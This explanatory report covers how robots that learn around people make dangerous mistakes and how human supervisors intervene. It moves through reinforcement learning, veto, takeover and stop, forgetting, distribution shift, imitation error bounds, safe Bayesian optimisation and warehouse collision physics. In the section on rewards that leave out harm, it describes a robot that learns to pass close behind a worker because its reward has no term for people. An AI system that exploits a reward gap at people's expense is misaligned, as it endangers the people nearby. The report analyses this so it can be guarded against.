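# Human intervention and the safety of robots that learn around people

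## What is a learning robot, and what does a human in the loop do?

A learning robot changes its behaviour in response to data, usually data from its own attempts at a task. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it senses. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and a learning algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers. Researchers have taught robots to walk, grasp and drive in this way, and companies now run learned policies in working warehouses. A policy still makes errors while it is improving, so developers often keep a person in the loop. This person, called the supervisor, watches the robot and can change what it does while it is acting. An intervention is anything the supervisor does to change the robot's behaviour.

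### One cycle of learning

A wheeled robot might, for example, have to find boxes in a storage area and bring them to a packing table. Twice a second it reads its sensors. These readings make up the state, which includes the distances to nearby obstacles, the position of the nearest box in the camera image and whether the robot is carrying something. The policy uses the state to pick one of five actions: forward, back, left, right or wait. The robot carries out that action for half a second and receives a reward, a number that a designer's program computes from what happened. In this example, the reward is 10 for delivering a box and 0 otherwise. The sensors then supply a new state and the cycle repeats.

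A single reward is a poor guide to a good action. Turning away from an empty shelf earns nothing at the time, yet it may lead to a box half a minute later. Reinforcement learning, which means learning a policy by trying actions and adjusting to the rewards that follow, therefore scores a policy by the whole stream of rewards to come. The score is the expected discounted return:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + … ]

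The formula adds up all the rewards the robot receives from now on if it starts in state s and follows the policy, shrinking each later reward by a further factor γ. The E means that this total is averaged over all the ways events might turn out. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, explains that setting γ to 1 − 1/T amounts to looking about T steps ahead. When γ is 0.95, that is 20 steps, or ten seconds for the box collector, and a delivery thirty seconds away counts for less than a twentieth of its 10 points. When γ is 0.99, the same delivery counts for more than half of them.

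The policy improves through many small corrections. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, the robot estimates the return for each action in each state and normally takes the action with the highest estimate. Suppose the estimate for turning left at a certain spot is 4.0. The robot turns left, earns nothing, and arrives in a state where the highest estimate is 6.0. Based on that step, the left turn is worth 0 + 0.95 × 6.0 = 5.7. If the algorithm closes a tenth of the gap between the old estimate and this value, the estimate rises to 4.17. After thousands of such corrections, turning left may have the highest estimate of the five actions.

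A robot that always took the action with the highest estimate would learn little about the other actions. Exploration means trying actions whose results the robot does not yet know. The simplest scheme picks an action at random with a small probability, say one time in ten. At two actions a second, the box collector then makes a random move about every five seconds. This scheme is as likely to pick a move with a terrible estimate as one with a nearly perfect estimate, while other schemes favour the more promising actions. Where the policy sets wheel speeds directly instead of choosing from a list, designers often add random noise to the speeds.

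Each half-second leaves a record with four entries: state, action, reward and next state. These records go into a replay buffer, and the algorithm draws batches from it repeatedly to reduce the driving time needed on the real robot. Most of the records come from earlier versions of the policy, so the algorithm must be able to learn about one policy from actions chosen by another, which is called off-policy learning. On-policy methods need fresh experience from the current policy. The actions can also come from a person, and *Reinforcement Learning* lists human demonstrations among the sources an off-policy method can use. *BEE* (2026), a method for training robots with human corrections, works this way. The correction overrides the policy's action, the step goes into the replay buffer like any other, and a copy of each corrected stretch goes into a second buffer that supplies half of every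 training batch. Imitation learning, by contrast, copies recorded human actions and can do without a reward.

### Why warehouses want robots that adapt

A conventionally programmed robot could also collect boxes. A programmer would instruct it to follow a line on the floor, stop at marker 14, lower its forks and return. The robot can react to its surroundings, for example by slowing down when a scanner detects an obstacle, but only in ways the programmer wrote. If somebody moves the shelf at marker 14, the robot fails in the same way every time until somebody edits the program. The fixed program is also an advantage, because engineers can read it, test it, and expect the robot to behave next month as it does today.

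This arrangement is harder to sustain in warehouses because conditions there keep changing. Stock changes with the season, suppliers alter their packaging, and managers rearrange aisles. Symbotic's *Teleoperations*, a company page about robots that carry cases through a storage structure, lists spills, open flaps, damaged packaging and misaligned cases among the problems the robots encounter. In effect, the company's engineers do the learning, by looking for patterns in the incidents that needed human help and then programming the robots to recover by themselves.

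Warehouses can avoid constantly editing their robots' programs by standardising box sizes and layouts, but suppliers and customers then have to follow the standard. Adaptable robots would loosen that constraint. However, *Hu-bot* (Miras, Mocanu and Eiben, 2023) raises the concern that learning methods make mistakes, and there may be people in the way in a warehouse.

### Where and when the robot learns

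How much the worry matters depends first on where the robot makes its mistakes. In simulation, a computer model of the robot and the building, the box collector can ram a shelf ten thousand times without endangering anyone. Much robot learning starts there for that reason, but Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023), in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*, regard some discrepancy between simulated and real conditions as inevitable. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, also point out that for many tasks nobody can simulate humans accurately, in particular how they change their behaviour in response to the machine. A robot that has practised around simulated pickers who walk along the aisles at constant speed is poorly prepared for real ones.

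The next place is a closed test cell, a fenced area with real robots, real boxes and controlled entry. The people exposed are the few technicians who go in to reset the boxes or repair a wheel. They know that the robot is learning, and they can switch it off before they enter. Sites set apart for learning can be large. *Tutor Intelligence launches second-generation intelligent warehouse robotics* (Dotson, 2026) describes a "classroom" of 100 two-armed robots that the company built because robotics has no equivalent of the internet's stock of training data. A test cell contains only the situations that somebody thought of setting up, so the robot can't learn from unplanned ones there.

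Unplanned events happen on a live warehouse floor without anyone staging them. The floor is also shared by pickers, forklift drivers, cleaners and visitors, most of whom had no part in the decision to train a robot there and may not know which machines are still learning. A robot can also run a learned policy on a live floor without learning there. Constantin (2026), in *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots*, reports on a company whose robots run a vision-language-action model (a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements) in customers' warehouses. Such a model can do all its learning elsewhere before it is installed.

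Robots also differ in whether they keep learning after deployment. In the simpler arrangement, developers train the policy, the learned rule the robot acts on, then test it, freeze it and ship it. In the other, the policy keeps changing while the robot is in service. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, built such a system for 16 two-armed robots. They first trained one shared policy on stored data. The robots then worked at eight tasks, including restocking groceries and making tea, and sent back records of their attempts and any human interventions. A central learner combined the new records with the old, updated the policy and sent it back to the robots. After typically a few hours, the shared policy succeeded in 95 per cent of attempts on average. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) extends the approach to 96 robots and aims for improvement without any human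 corrections.

The argument for letting robots learn in service is that no training set covers everything a robot will meet, and Wang and colleagues make it persuasively for rare failures and unfamiliar objects. But people who work beside such a robot may find that it acts differently on Friday than it did on Monday. The risk to them depends heavily on how each new policy is deployed. A fleet can record its experience among people while the learning algorithm runs in a data centre and engineers test each new version before release, so that workers only encounter a series of fixed policies. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a check in which developers compare the candidate policy with its parent on new and earlier tasks, and decide separately whether to activate it on a particular robot. A robot that explores and updates itself in the aisle without such a check exposes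 people to every intermediate version.

### Veto, takeover and stop

People help robots learn by recording demonstrations, scoring attempts and designing rewards. An intervention differs because it affects the robot immediately, before or during the movement that worries the supervisor. Interventions take three forms.

A veto blocks an action before the robot carries it out and substitutes a safe one. Saunders and colleagues, who tested the idea on video games, placed a human between the learning program and its environment. At every step the human saw the current state and the action the program proposed. If the action was catastrophic, the human replaced it with a safe one, and the program received a penalty in place of its reward. They defined a catastrophic action as one the human overseer would find unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. In their example,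 a car learning to drive may crawl along for weeks but must never hit a pedestrian. The definition leaves the judgement to the overseer, so nobody has to list every forbidden act in advance.

In a takeover, the supervisor steers the robot directly, then hands control back to the policy. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, use the example of a rally car. The expert watches the learner drive, takes the controls when the car starts to skid off the track, recovers it, and returns control. A takeover requires more skill than a veto, because a supervisor who can see that a movement is wrong may still be clumsy at steering.

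A stop halts the robot until someone restarts it. It takes the least skill of the three, but it interrupts the task and leaves the robot wherever it was, which may be across a walkway.

Suppose the box collector reaches the end of an aisle where a picker is kneeling, half hidden by a pallet, and the policy chooses "forward". With a veto, the supervisor's console blocks that command and sends "wait" instead; half a second later the policy chooses again, possibly "forward". With a takeover, the supervisor backs the robot up, drives it round by the next aisle and hands control back to the policy. With a stop, the wheels lock and someone walks over. A veto works only if the supervisor has time to judge the command before the robot moves, whereas a takeover or stop can begin after it has started moving. All three depend on a person noticing the picker. Safety-rated functions, such as a certified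 stop triggered by a laser scanner, are a separate layer of protection that does not depend on a person noticing.

### Protecting people and helping a stuck robot

The job of many people who already operate warehouse robots remotely is to get stuck machines moving, not to supervise in this sense. Communications of the ACM described a centre in Singapore where the company Cognicept employed 14 remote operators. When a robot hit a problem, the operators received an alert, and one of them looked through its cameras and steered it out of trouble. The company hoped to cut failure rates from around 25 per cent in some cases to 1 per cent. *Enhancing Robotic Unstructured Bin-Picking Performance by Enabling Remote Human Interventions*, by Kaipa, Kankanhalli-Nagendra and colleagues, describes a system in which the robot requests help from a remote human when its computed confidence that it has recognised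 and correctly located a part in a bin falls below a threshold.

This is task assistance, which differs from safety supervision. The robot or its monitoring software alerts the operator, usually after the robot has stopped, and a slow response reduces throughput somewhat. A safety supervisor can't wait for an alert, because a dangerous robot is typically moving and its software may not detect a problem. The supervisor has to be watching already, and a slow response can lead to an injury. An operator handling a queue of alerts from dozens of robots may be good at task assistance but is in a poor position to supervise safety.

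The two jobs overlap. Symbotic says that remote operators can now resolve nearly ninety per cent of the cases in which a robot fails to recover alone. Without them, staff have to shut down a section of the structure and go in. By reducing these entries, task assistance reduces people's exposure to the machines, even though the operators aren't guarding anyone. In an open aisle, it can increase exposure, because the operator who frees a stuck robot is driving it and has to look out for anyone standing beside it.

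The difference also affects how to read published figures. According to Constantin, Nomagic says its model halved the number of human interventions its robots caused. That is good evidence that the robots need less help, but it would be evidence about injuries only if the log showed which interventions had kept a robot away from a person. Research measures can also mix interventions for safety with interventions that help the robot finish a task. *UniIntervene++* (2026) compares training methods partly by the share of training steps under human control. That share includes both takeovers early in exploration, when an immature policy may enter unsafe states, and corrections on tasks where automated help alone produced no further successes. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends recording the different roles of an intervention separately, because otherwise a single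 takeover can be counted as protection, as a training example and as a sign of the robot's independence.

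## Why do robots make dangerous mistakes while they learn?

A learning robot makes mistakes for several reasons, and fixing one may not help with the others. Some mistakes happen because the robot has to learn by trying actions whose results it does not know. Others happen because its data, reward or training conditions left something out. The box-collecting robot from the previous section could make all these kinds of mistakes.

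### Random exploration

Suppose a robot picks ten actions a second and its designers make 1 per cent of them random. It then takes 36,000 actions an hour, of which 360 are random. Most of these do no harm. In an empty aisle, a random move to the left lasts a tenth of a second and shifts a slow robot a few centimetres, and the policy corrects for it at the next step. But random actions are just as likely when the robot is near a person. If it spends 2 per cent of its time within reach of someone, it will take about seven random actions an hour there.

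Adding random noise to a robot's actions to make it explore carries a similar risk. In *BEE*, the robot adds small Gaussian noise to the policy's action during training, but not during evaluation or deployment. Most draws are close to zero, but about one in 370 is more than three standard deviations from zero. At ten draws a second, that is nearly a hundred unusually large deviations an hour, unless the designers clip them.

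Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) trained a legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot with a person ready to take over. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, their paper on the work, names collisions during exploration as a main risk of reinforcement learning on real machines. Designers can lower the share of random actions as training goes on, but this does little to make the early hours safer, when the policy itself is at its worst.

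### Learning about a danger by meeting it

The robot could still be dangerous without the random actions, because the action with the highest estimated value can also be dangerous. A model-free method, such as Q-learning, cannot find this out in advance because it learns the value of actions directly from experience, without a model that predicts what each action will do. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model-free learner avoids a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action, or a similar one, and learned from the result. Gu and colleagues make the same point about robots that explore around people.

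Suppose the box collector has driven down a clear aisle thousands of times, and its estimate for "forward" there is 5.0. One day a picker kneels in the aisle. Nothing in the robot's data connects that shape with harm, so the estimate stays near 5.0 and the robot drives on. The designer may have set a penalty of 100 points for hitting someone, but the penalty has no effect until the robot injures the picker. The algorithm then moves the estimate a tenth of the way from 5.0 towards −100, to −5.5, and the robot learns to avoid driving forward in that situation.

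The words "or a similar one" allow for learning from a substitute accident. If the box collector has struck padded dummies in a test cell, the network may also lower its estimate for driving at a person. Whether it does depends on how similarly the network processes dummies and people, which developers can find out only by testing. Saunders and colleagues also accept that model-based methods, which predict the result of an action before the robot takes it, have some advantage. But those predictions must be based either on data that includes comparable accidents or on physics that engineers have programmed.

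### Forgetting a danger after learning to avoid it

A robot that has learned from a collision to keep its distance may later forget to do so and collide again. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) showed that their programs learned to avoid a danger, forgot it, and ran into it again for as long as training continued.

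The box collector begins to forget collisions once it has learned to avoid people, because it no longer records new ones. The replay buffer has limited room, so records of uneventful driving gradually replace the old collisions. A robot that takes ten actions a second replaces a buffer of a million records in about 28 hours. After that, no training batch contains a collision. Each update on uneventful driving may also shift the network's estimates for states near people, and the buffer has no collision records left to correct them. Eventually the network may again give "forward" the highest estimate when a picker is kneeling in front of the robot.

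A larger buffer only delays this forgetting. Lipton and colleagues argue that even when the algorithm samples from everything the robot has experienced, the states it no longer visits shrink to a tiny share of the data. A neural network uses the same internal numbers for all states, so learning about one state can change its output for others. A lookup table with a separate entry for every state would not forget in this way, but a real robot meets too many states for a table.

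Lipton and colleagues built a simple game to isolate the effect. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and at each turn steps 0.01 to the left or right, with a little random noise. The reward at each turn equals the position, so higher positions earn more, but a player who passes 1 falls off and the game ends. To stay safe, the player only has to step left whenever it passes a threshold short of the edge. A deep Q-network, which is Q-learning with a neural network supplying the estimates, quickly found a good policy. With more training, it switched to always stepping right, and the player fell. On Cart-Pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the same algorithm eventually failed at a constant rate. Saunders and colleagues later measured similar forgetting in a video game.

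Raising the penalty does not help, because the penalty is deleted from the buffer along with the record that contains it. Lipton and colleagues also tried drawing the catastrophic records more often, without improvement. A second network, the fear model, worked better. It estimates the chance of a catastrophe within the next few steps. It trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, which are stored separately, and the dangerous states are never deleted. The learning algorithm then subtracts the estimated danger, after scaling it, from the value of an action. In the hill game, the falls stopped within 14 runs, but in the video game Seaquest, the score rose while the rate of catastrophes stayed about the same. The fear model also needs catastrophes to train on, so it can prevent later injuries but not the first.

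### Harm that the reward leaves out

A robot can also learn its task perfectly and still be dangerous if its reward doesn't account for the people around it. Suppose the box collector can reach the packing table in ten seconds by one route, or in seven by passing close behind a picker's back. At two actions a second and a discount factor of 0.95, the delivery is worth 10 × 0.95²⁰, or about 3.6 points, by the slower route and 10 × 0.95¹⁴, or about 4.9, by the faster one. The algorithm will settle on the faster route because the reward has no term for the picker.

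Adding a penalty for collisions may not be enough. Suppose the short route leads to a collision once in a thousand trips, and the penalty for each collision is 100 points. The penalty then averages at most 0.1 points a trip, while the short route gains 1.3. The penalty would have to reach about 1,300 points before the longer route scored higher. The 999 trips that narrowly miss the picker score the same as trips down an empty aisle, so the robot learns nothing from them. For near misses to lower the score, the designer has to penalise closeness or speed around people, and the robot's sensors have to measure both reliably.

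Lipton and colleagues describe an imaginary barber robot with the same flaw. The robot earns more reward for a closer shave, which encourages closer contact at a steeper angle, but the reward doesn't reflect that going slightly past the best shave causes a cut. Rewards in current research are often even simpler. Three of the four tasks in *BEE* reward the robot only for completion.

Performance measures can have the same gap. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) examines agents that follow written directions through buildings. Researchers usually score these agents on whether they reach the target and how efficiently they follow the route. In the usual simulators, an agent that hits an obstacle can slide along it and carry on, so a collision may not lower its score. When the benchmark instead blocked forward motion after a collision, a simple guard against collisions cut the number of colliding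 steps by 62 to 98 per cent and raised success by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points across five agents. The guard raised success because collisions now impeded the agents. It would not raise the success score of a robot that can brush past a person and still deliver its box. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a benchmark for the vision-language-action models described in the previous section, likewise finds that even the strongest models often complete tasks unsafely.

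### Conditions the robot did not train on

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a robot trained on and those it now meets. A neural network produces an action for any input, even one unlike anything in its training data, and that action may look as decisive as any other.

Dangerous mistakes are common when a robot moves from simulation to a real floor. Suppose the simulated box collector needs half a metre to stop, and its policy learns to brake 60 centimetres from a person. On a dusty concrete floor, the real robot needs 80 centimetres, so it brakes where it learned to and hits the person. Engineers can measure the braking distance and correct the simulation, but other differences are harder to remove. Peng and colleagues give human behaviour and noisy camera images as examples.

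The shift can also come from the warehouse, where layout and appearance keep changing. *ForesightSafety-VLA* found that changes in a scene's layout and appearance reduced safety far more than changes in the wording of the instructions.

Learning also causes a shift. As the box collector improves, it drives faster and reaches parts of the building it rarely reached before. Its earlier records contain few examples of those speeds and places, so it can make a dangerous mistake late in training, after weeks of steady progress.

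### Copying errors that compound

Imitation learning avoids two of these causes because it needs neither random exploration nor a reward. However, a policy that copies an expert can produce its own distribution shift. Suppose a robot has learned from recordings of a skilled driver who always stayed near the middle of the aisle. A small steering error takes the robot towards the shelves, where the recordings contain few examples. The robot is more likely to make a second error there, which takes it further from anything the driver did.

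Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write the bound as:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here T is the number of steps in the task, π is the learned policy and π* is the expert. J is the total expected cost over the task, where each step costs between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert visited. If a step costs 1 when the robot is off course and 0 otherwise, J is the expected number of steps off course.

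A robot that picks ten actions a second takes T = 100 actions in a ten-second drive. Suppose its policy differs from the expert once in a thousand actions, so ε = 0.001. Then T²ε = 10,000 × 0.001 = 10, and the robot may spend up to 10 more steps off course than the expert. If it returned to the right path immediately after each error, the figure would be Tε = 0.1. Doubling the drive to 20 seconds raises T²ε to 40.

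*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short argument for the T² in the bound. If the robot never recovers from its first error, an error at step t spoils the remaining T − t + 1 steps. The probability that the first error comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). Multiplying these two quantities and summing over all t gives the average number of spoiled steps, which cannot exceed T²ε. For the ten-second drive, the average is about 4.9 steps, roughly half the bound. About nine drives in ten contain no error, while in the tenth the robot is off course for around half the drive. An engineer who watches only a few test drives may well see no errors.

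The bound is a worst case. Ross and colleagues note that the extra cost does grow quadratically in some problems, but a robot that drifts two centimetres and corrects itself does much better. In their remedy, DAgger, the expert supplies the right actions for situations that the learner reaches. The formula also counts departures from the expert's behaviour, not injuries, so it cannot be used to predict how many people a robot will hit in a warehouse.

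For many robots, errors can grow even faster than quadratically with the length of the task. The argument above assumes that a policy can match the expert's action exactly most of the time, which is reasonable for a choice among five moves but not for a steering angle that can take any value. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the growth can be exponential in the continuous case. This holds for policies that respond smoothly and deterministically to the current state, even in systems where the effect of a small push dies away by itself. In a test system built to be difficult, applying no control eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned policies. Two techniques now popular in robotics reduced the problem. Diffusion policies generate actions from random noise in a series of steps, and action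 chunking commits the policy to several actions at once. However, a robot that carries out a whole chunk without looking again reacts later to someone who steps in front of it.

### Evolutionary search and Bayesian optimisation

Some learning methods run a complete controller for a while, score it, and use the score to choose the next one, rather than adjusting a policy step by step. Evolutionary search, for example, keeps a population of controllers, ranks them by performance, discards the worst and makes randomly altered copies of the best. A search with 20 controllers and 50 rounds takes 1,000 trials. Poor controllers can be identified only by running them, and the random alterations keep producing more. A controller that drives at full speed towards the packing table is ranked low only after its trial, when it may already have hit someone. Running the search in simulation avoids this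 danger, but the differences between simulation and the real floor become a problem again.

Bayesian optimisation needs far fewer trials. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far. The model predicts a score for each untested setting and estimates the uncertainty, and a common rule is to test the setting with the highest plausible score. Suppose the model predicts a score of 5 ± 0.5 for a top speed of 1 metre a second, and 4 ± 3 for 1.8 metres a second. The plausible maximum is 5.5 for the slower speed and 7 for the faster, so the algorithm tries the faster one. The rule therefore tends to select settings about which little is known, and some of those are unsafe.

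SafeOpt is a version of Bayesian optimisation that tests only settings it predicts to be safe. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extended it to handle several safety requirements separately from performance. Each requirement is a measured quantity that must stay above zero, such as the robot's smallest distance from an obstacle minus a required margin. The algorithm computes a cautious lower estimate of that quantity and works outwards from settings that are already safe. If the lower estimate at 0.8 metres a second is 0.6 metres, and each extra metre a second can reduce the quantity by at most 2 metres, then every speed up to 1.1 metres a second is safe to test. Among the safe settings that could be the best or could extend the safe region, the algorithm tests the most uncertain one.

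The guarantee is that, with a probability the user chooses in advance, the search never tests an unsafe setting. It depends on several assumptions:

- Engineers know at least one safe setting from which the search can start.
- Each safety quantity changes smoothly as the settings change, and engineers know a valid limit on how irregular it can be. Formally, this is a bound on the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a family of functions that the statistical model determines.
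- Measurement errors average out to zero and are rarely extreme.
- Where outside conditions vary, such as the load or the state of the battery, the algorithm already has a safe setting for every condition that arises.

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a small four-rotor drone. Over 30 flights, the algorithm tuned two of the controller's settings without trying any unsafe values, although the range it searched included values certain to cause a crash. In a second experiment, with a different controller, the same search without the safety constraint eventually tried unsafe values.

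The assumptions are hard to satisfy outside such experiments. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) found that every earlier implementation they knew of had replaced the proven error margins with rules of thumb, which voids the guarantee. Berkenkamp and colleagues, for example, used a fixed margin of two standard deviations in the 30 flights. Fiedler and colleagues also argue that engineers currently have no way to derive the required limit on irregularity from what they know about a machine, and their simulations show that a wrong limit leads to unsafe tests. Their alternative requires only a known maximum rate of change and bounded measurement errors, which engineers can sometimes obtain from physics.

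Even then, the method is better suited to adjusting a handful of settings than a neural network with millions of internal numbers. In a warehouse, the distance between robot and person also depends on where the person walks. A speed that left plenty of room in thirty trials may leave none in the next if a picker steps out from behind a pallet.

### Do pretrained models explore less?

Many robots now start from a vision-language-action model that has already learned from large collections of demonstrations, so they don't need to move at random to discover how to grasp a box. In *BEE*, the pretrained model stays fixed, and reinforcement learning trains only a small additional policy that adjusts the model's proposed actions, with a term that discourages large departures from them. This surely reduces the risk from exploration. Years earlier, Saunders and colleagues wrote that a policy that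 starts from human demonstrations is much safer than one that starts at random. They added that any deviation from the human's behaviour can still be unsafe, and that later reinforcement learning can introduce catastrophic behaviour.

Recent tests support the first of these warnings. In *VLA-Stem*, Zou, Yu and colleagues (2026) further trained π0.5, an openly available vision-language-action model, on 100 demonstrations for each of three simulated tasks. With no added obstacles, it succeeded in 61 to 75 per cent of attempts. With fixed or moving obstacles, it collided in 59 to 93 per cent of attempts and completed at most 17 per cent without a collision. Additional training on examples of obstacle avoidance roughly halved the collision rate when the robot had to pick up a cube. When it had to stack cubes among fixed obstacles, the collision rate went from 73 to 75 per cent, and collision-free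 success fell almost to zero. The obstacles were objects, some deliberately placed close to the target, so these figures do not predict how often a robot would hit a person. They do show that a model can perform a task competently yet have hardly any ability to avoid obstacles.

There is less evidence about people, but it supports the same conclusion. In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built simulated tasks in which the robot has to work with stand-ins for people and move around hands holding objects. They conclude that current models do not reliably meet the safety requirements of close work with people, although more varied training did produce safer movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a review of the field, notes that current systems often have no way to detect and avoid a person who unexpectedly enters the workspace. *Scaling by Diversified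 Experience for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes how small errors in these models' actions still accumulate until the robot sees situations outside its training data and fails.

Those failures are a reason to continue training on the real robot, where it has to explore again. Before reinforcement learning, the model in *BEE* succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts at plugging in a phone charger, 36.7 per cent at aligning a cloth and none at hanging up a packet of snacks. For the snack packet, pretraining gave the robot no successful behaviour to refine, and it received a reward only when it succeeded. A method that explored without human corrections reached a success rate of 13.3 per cent, while *BEE*, which used them, reached 85 per cent.

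A policy can also get worse while it learns. On the phone charger task, the success rate of a competing method called RLT fell from 90 per cent to 58.3 per cent when it received the same amount of data as the other methods. It needed about three times as much data to reach 96.7 per cent. The failed insertions put nobody at risk, but anyone who had judged the robot by its original 90 per cent would have been working beside a considerably worse policy during part of its training. *WoVR* (2026) reports that methods that reuse old data or human interventions to fine-tune these models often lose performance during online updates.

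Several groups therefore move the trials off the robot. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains the policy inside a world model, a network that predicts what the cameras would show after each action, and estimates a penalty for unsafe contact separately from the reward. Collisions during this training are only predicted, so they cause no damage. The method depends on accurate predictions, and *SafeDojo* has to compensate for a mismatch, because the world model trains on clean recordings but must later predict from its own imperfect images. If the world model misses a collision, the policy receives no penalty for that movement and may repeat it on the real robot.

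## Why is the same mistake more dangerous in a warehouse with people in it?

A wrong turn by the box collector may dent a shelf in an empty test cell but may break a picker's leg in a working aisle, even if the policy and its error rate are the same in both places. The harm depends on who is nearby, how fast and heavy the robot is, and whether the person has room to move away.

### The warehouse floor

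Warehouse work is already hazardous. Occupational Health & Safety (2026), a trade magazine, quotes US Labor Department figures of 5.5 injuries and illnesses per 100 warehouse employees, about twice the 2.7 per 100 across private industry. The rate is 5.9 in e-commerce fulfilment centres, which pack individual customers' orders. These rates include every cause, so they do not isolate the risk from robots.

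Robots share the floor with many other machines. A warehouse inspection guide from the Texas Department of Insurance covers conveyors, hoists, dock equipment, automated guided vehicles and autonomous mobile robots. A guided vehicle typically follows routes engineers have laid down, while a mobile robot plans its own way around obstacles. Forklift drivers may use the same aisles, and they often get on and off their trucks. RecallCheck's *Ricoh Logistics Corporation*, a copy of an official injury report, describes an accident in Georgia in April 2017. A temporary worker got off a clamp truck, a forklift that grips its load from the sides, and an automated guided vehicle pinned him against it. He went to hospital with pelvic and abdominal injuries. A robot that treats a parked truck as a fixed obstacle may plan to pass close beside it, leaving no room for a driver to step down.

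Tall racks hide people. Suppose the box-collecting robot and a picker approach the same corner from different aisles, both at 1.5 metres a second, and neither can see the other until both are 1.5 metres from it. They will meet one second later. The policy chooses only two actions in that time, and the robot also needs some distance to stop. A supervisor watching through the robot's camera sees the picker no earlier than the robot does.

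Changes to the layout can create new blind corners. A pallet left at the end of an aisle may hide a picker where the robot had a clear view the day before.

People in a warehouse also work under time pressure. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) summarises a study that drew partly on thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers. Workers at robotic sites reported much higher targets than those at conventional sites, with pick rates two to three times as high in some cases. The repetitive routine made some of them "zone out". A picker who is hurrying or inattentive is less likely to notice a robot, or to wait for it to pass.

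### Why operators want to remove the fences

For decades, factories kept people away from dangerous robots. A typical robot cell has walls or a fence, and its gates have interlocks, switches that stop the robot when someone opens the gate. A fence protects people from every kind of mistake in the previous section because it works regardless of what the robot does inside.

A safeguard that relies on a gate being opened fails if somebody gets in another way. BHHC Safety Center's *Warehouse automation, robots, AGVs and worker interaction* reproduces an official account of a worker's death in March 2004, in a robot cell with solid walls on three sides and a chain-link fence on the fourth. The robot's arm trapped the worker's head or neck against a testing machine. Investigators found the gates closed, so the worker may have climbed the fence or crawled through an opening meant for the conveyor.

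A fence suits a welding arm that stays in one place. The box collector has to fetch boxes from the aisles where people pick, and a fence around those aisles would shut the pickers out. Manufacturers also have reasons to do without fences, according to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), a review of the safety limits for contact between people and robots. Robots that work without cages take less time to set up, which makes small batches cheaper to produce. The review also cites studies in which people and robots working together cut cycle times by up to 50 per cent compared with people working alone.

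Zanella and colleagues also warn that users may believe a robot designed for collaboration is inherently safe, and so take too few precautions. An arm that is harmless with a soft gripper can be dangerous when it carries a blade. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2, an international standard for installing industrial robots, therefore applies the word "collaborative" to a whole application and not to a robot.

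Amazon delivered the millionth robot to its warehouses in June 2025, and says that robots help with 75 per cent of its orders worldwide. GeekWire's *Amazon's robot workforce hits 1 million* puts the number of people in those warehouses at about 1.2 million. But the robots do very different jobs. BTW Media's *Amazon robotics at one million machines* describes the company's Hercules units, which follow a structured grid and carry shelves to workers. They have less reason to drive among people than robots that work in open aisles. The one-million total does not show how many robots share space with people, or how many run learned policies.

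Humanoid robots could work even closer to people, since their makers design them for tasks that people now do by hand. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports on an agreement between GXO, a logistics company, and Apptronik, which makes a humanoid called Apollo. The companies plan to test Apollo in working warehouses from 2027 on picking, packing, sorting and moving cases. If the trials meet agreed targets for performance, safety and operations, the companies intend to deploy up to 1,000 of the robots over four years, starting in North America in late 2027.

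### How hard a robot arm hits

Engineers estimate the force when a robot arm hits someone using a simple model from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people. The model treats the robot and the body part as two masses, and the flesh between them as a spring. At the moment of contact, the robot is moving towards the person at speed v. The spring compresses, slowing the robot and pushing the person back, until both move at the same speed. The compression and the force are greatest when the speeds match.

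The energy that has gone into the spring by then is ½μv². Here μ is the reduced mass, which combines the two masses:

1/μ = 1/m_human + 1/m_robot

A spring of stiffness k that is pushing back with force F stores an energy of F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the peak force:

F = v·√(kμ)

The force therefore grows in proportion to the speed. A robot that moves four times as fast hits four times as hard.

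*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) gives the specification's values for each part of the body. For the chest, the effective mass is 40 kilograms, the stiffness is 25 newtons per millimetre and the force limit is 140 newtons, about the weight of a 14-kilogram object. The robot's effective mass is its load plus half the mass of its moving parts. An arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts carrying a 5-kilogram box therefore has an effective mass of 15 kilograms.

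For this arm and a person's chest, μ is 10.9 kilograms. At 0.25 metres a second, the peak force is 0.25 × √(25,000 × 10.9), or about 131 newtons, just under the limit. At 1 metre a second, it is about 522 newtons, nearly four times the limit. In the model, the force peaks about 33 milliseconds after contact, far too soon for anyone to intervene.

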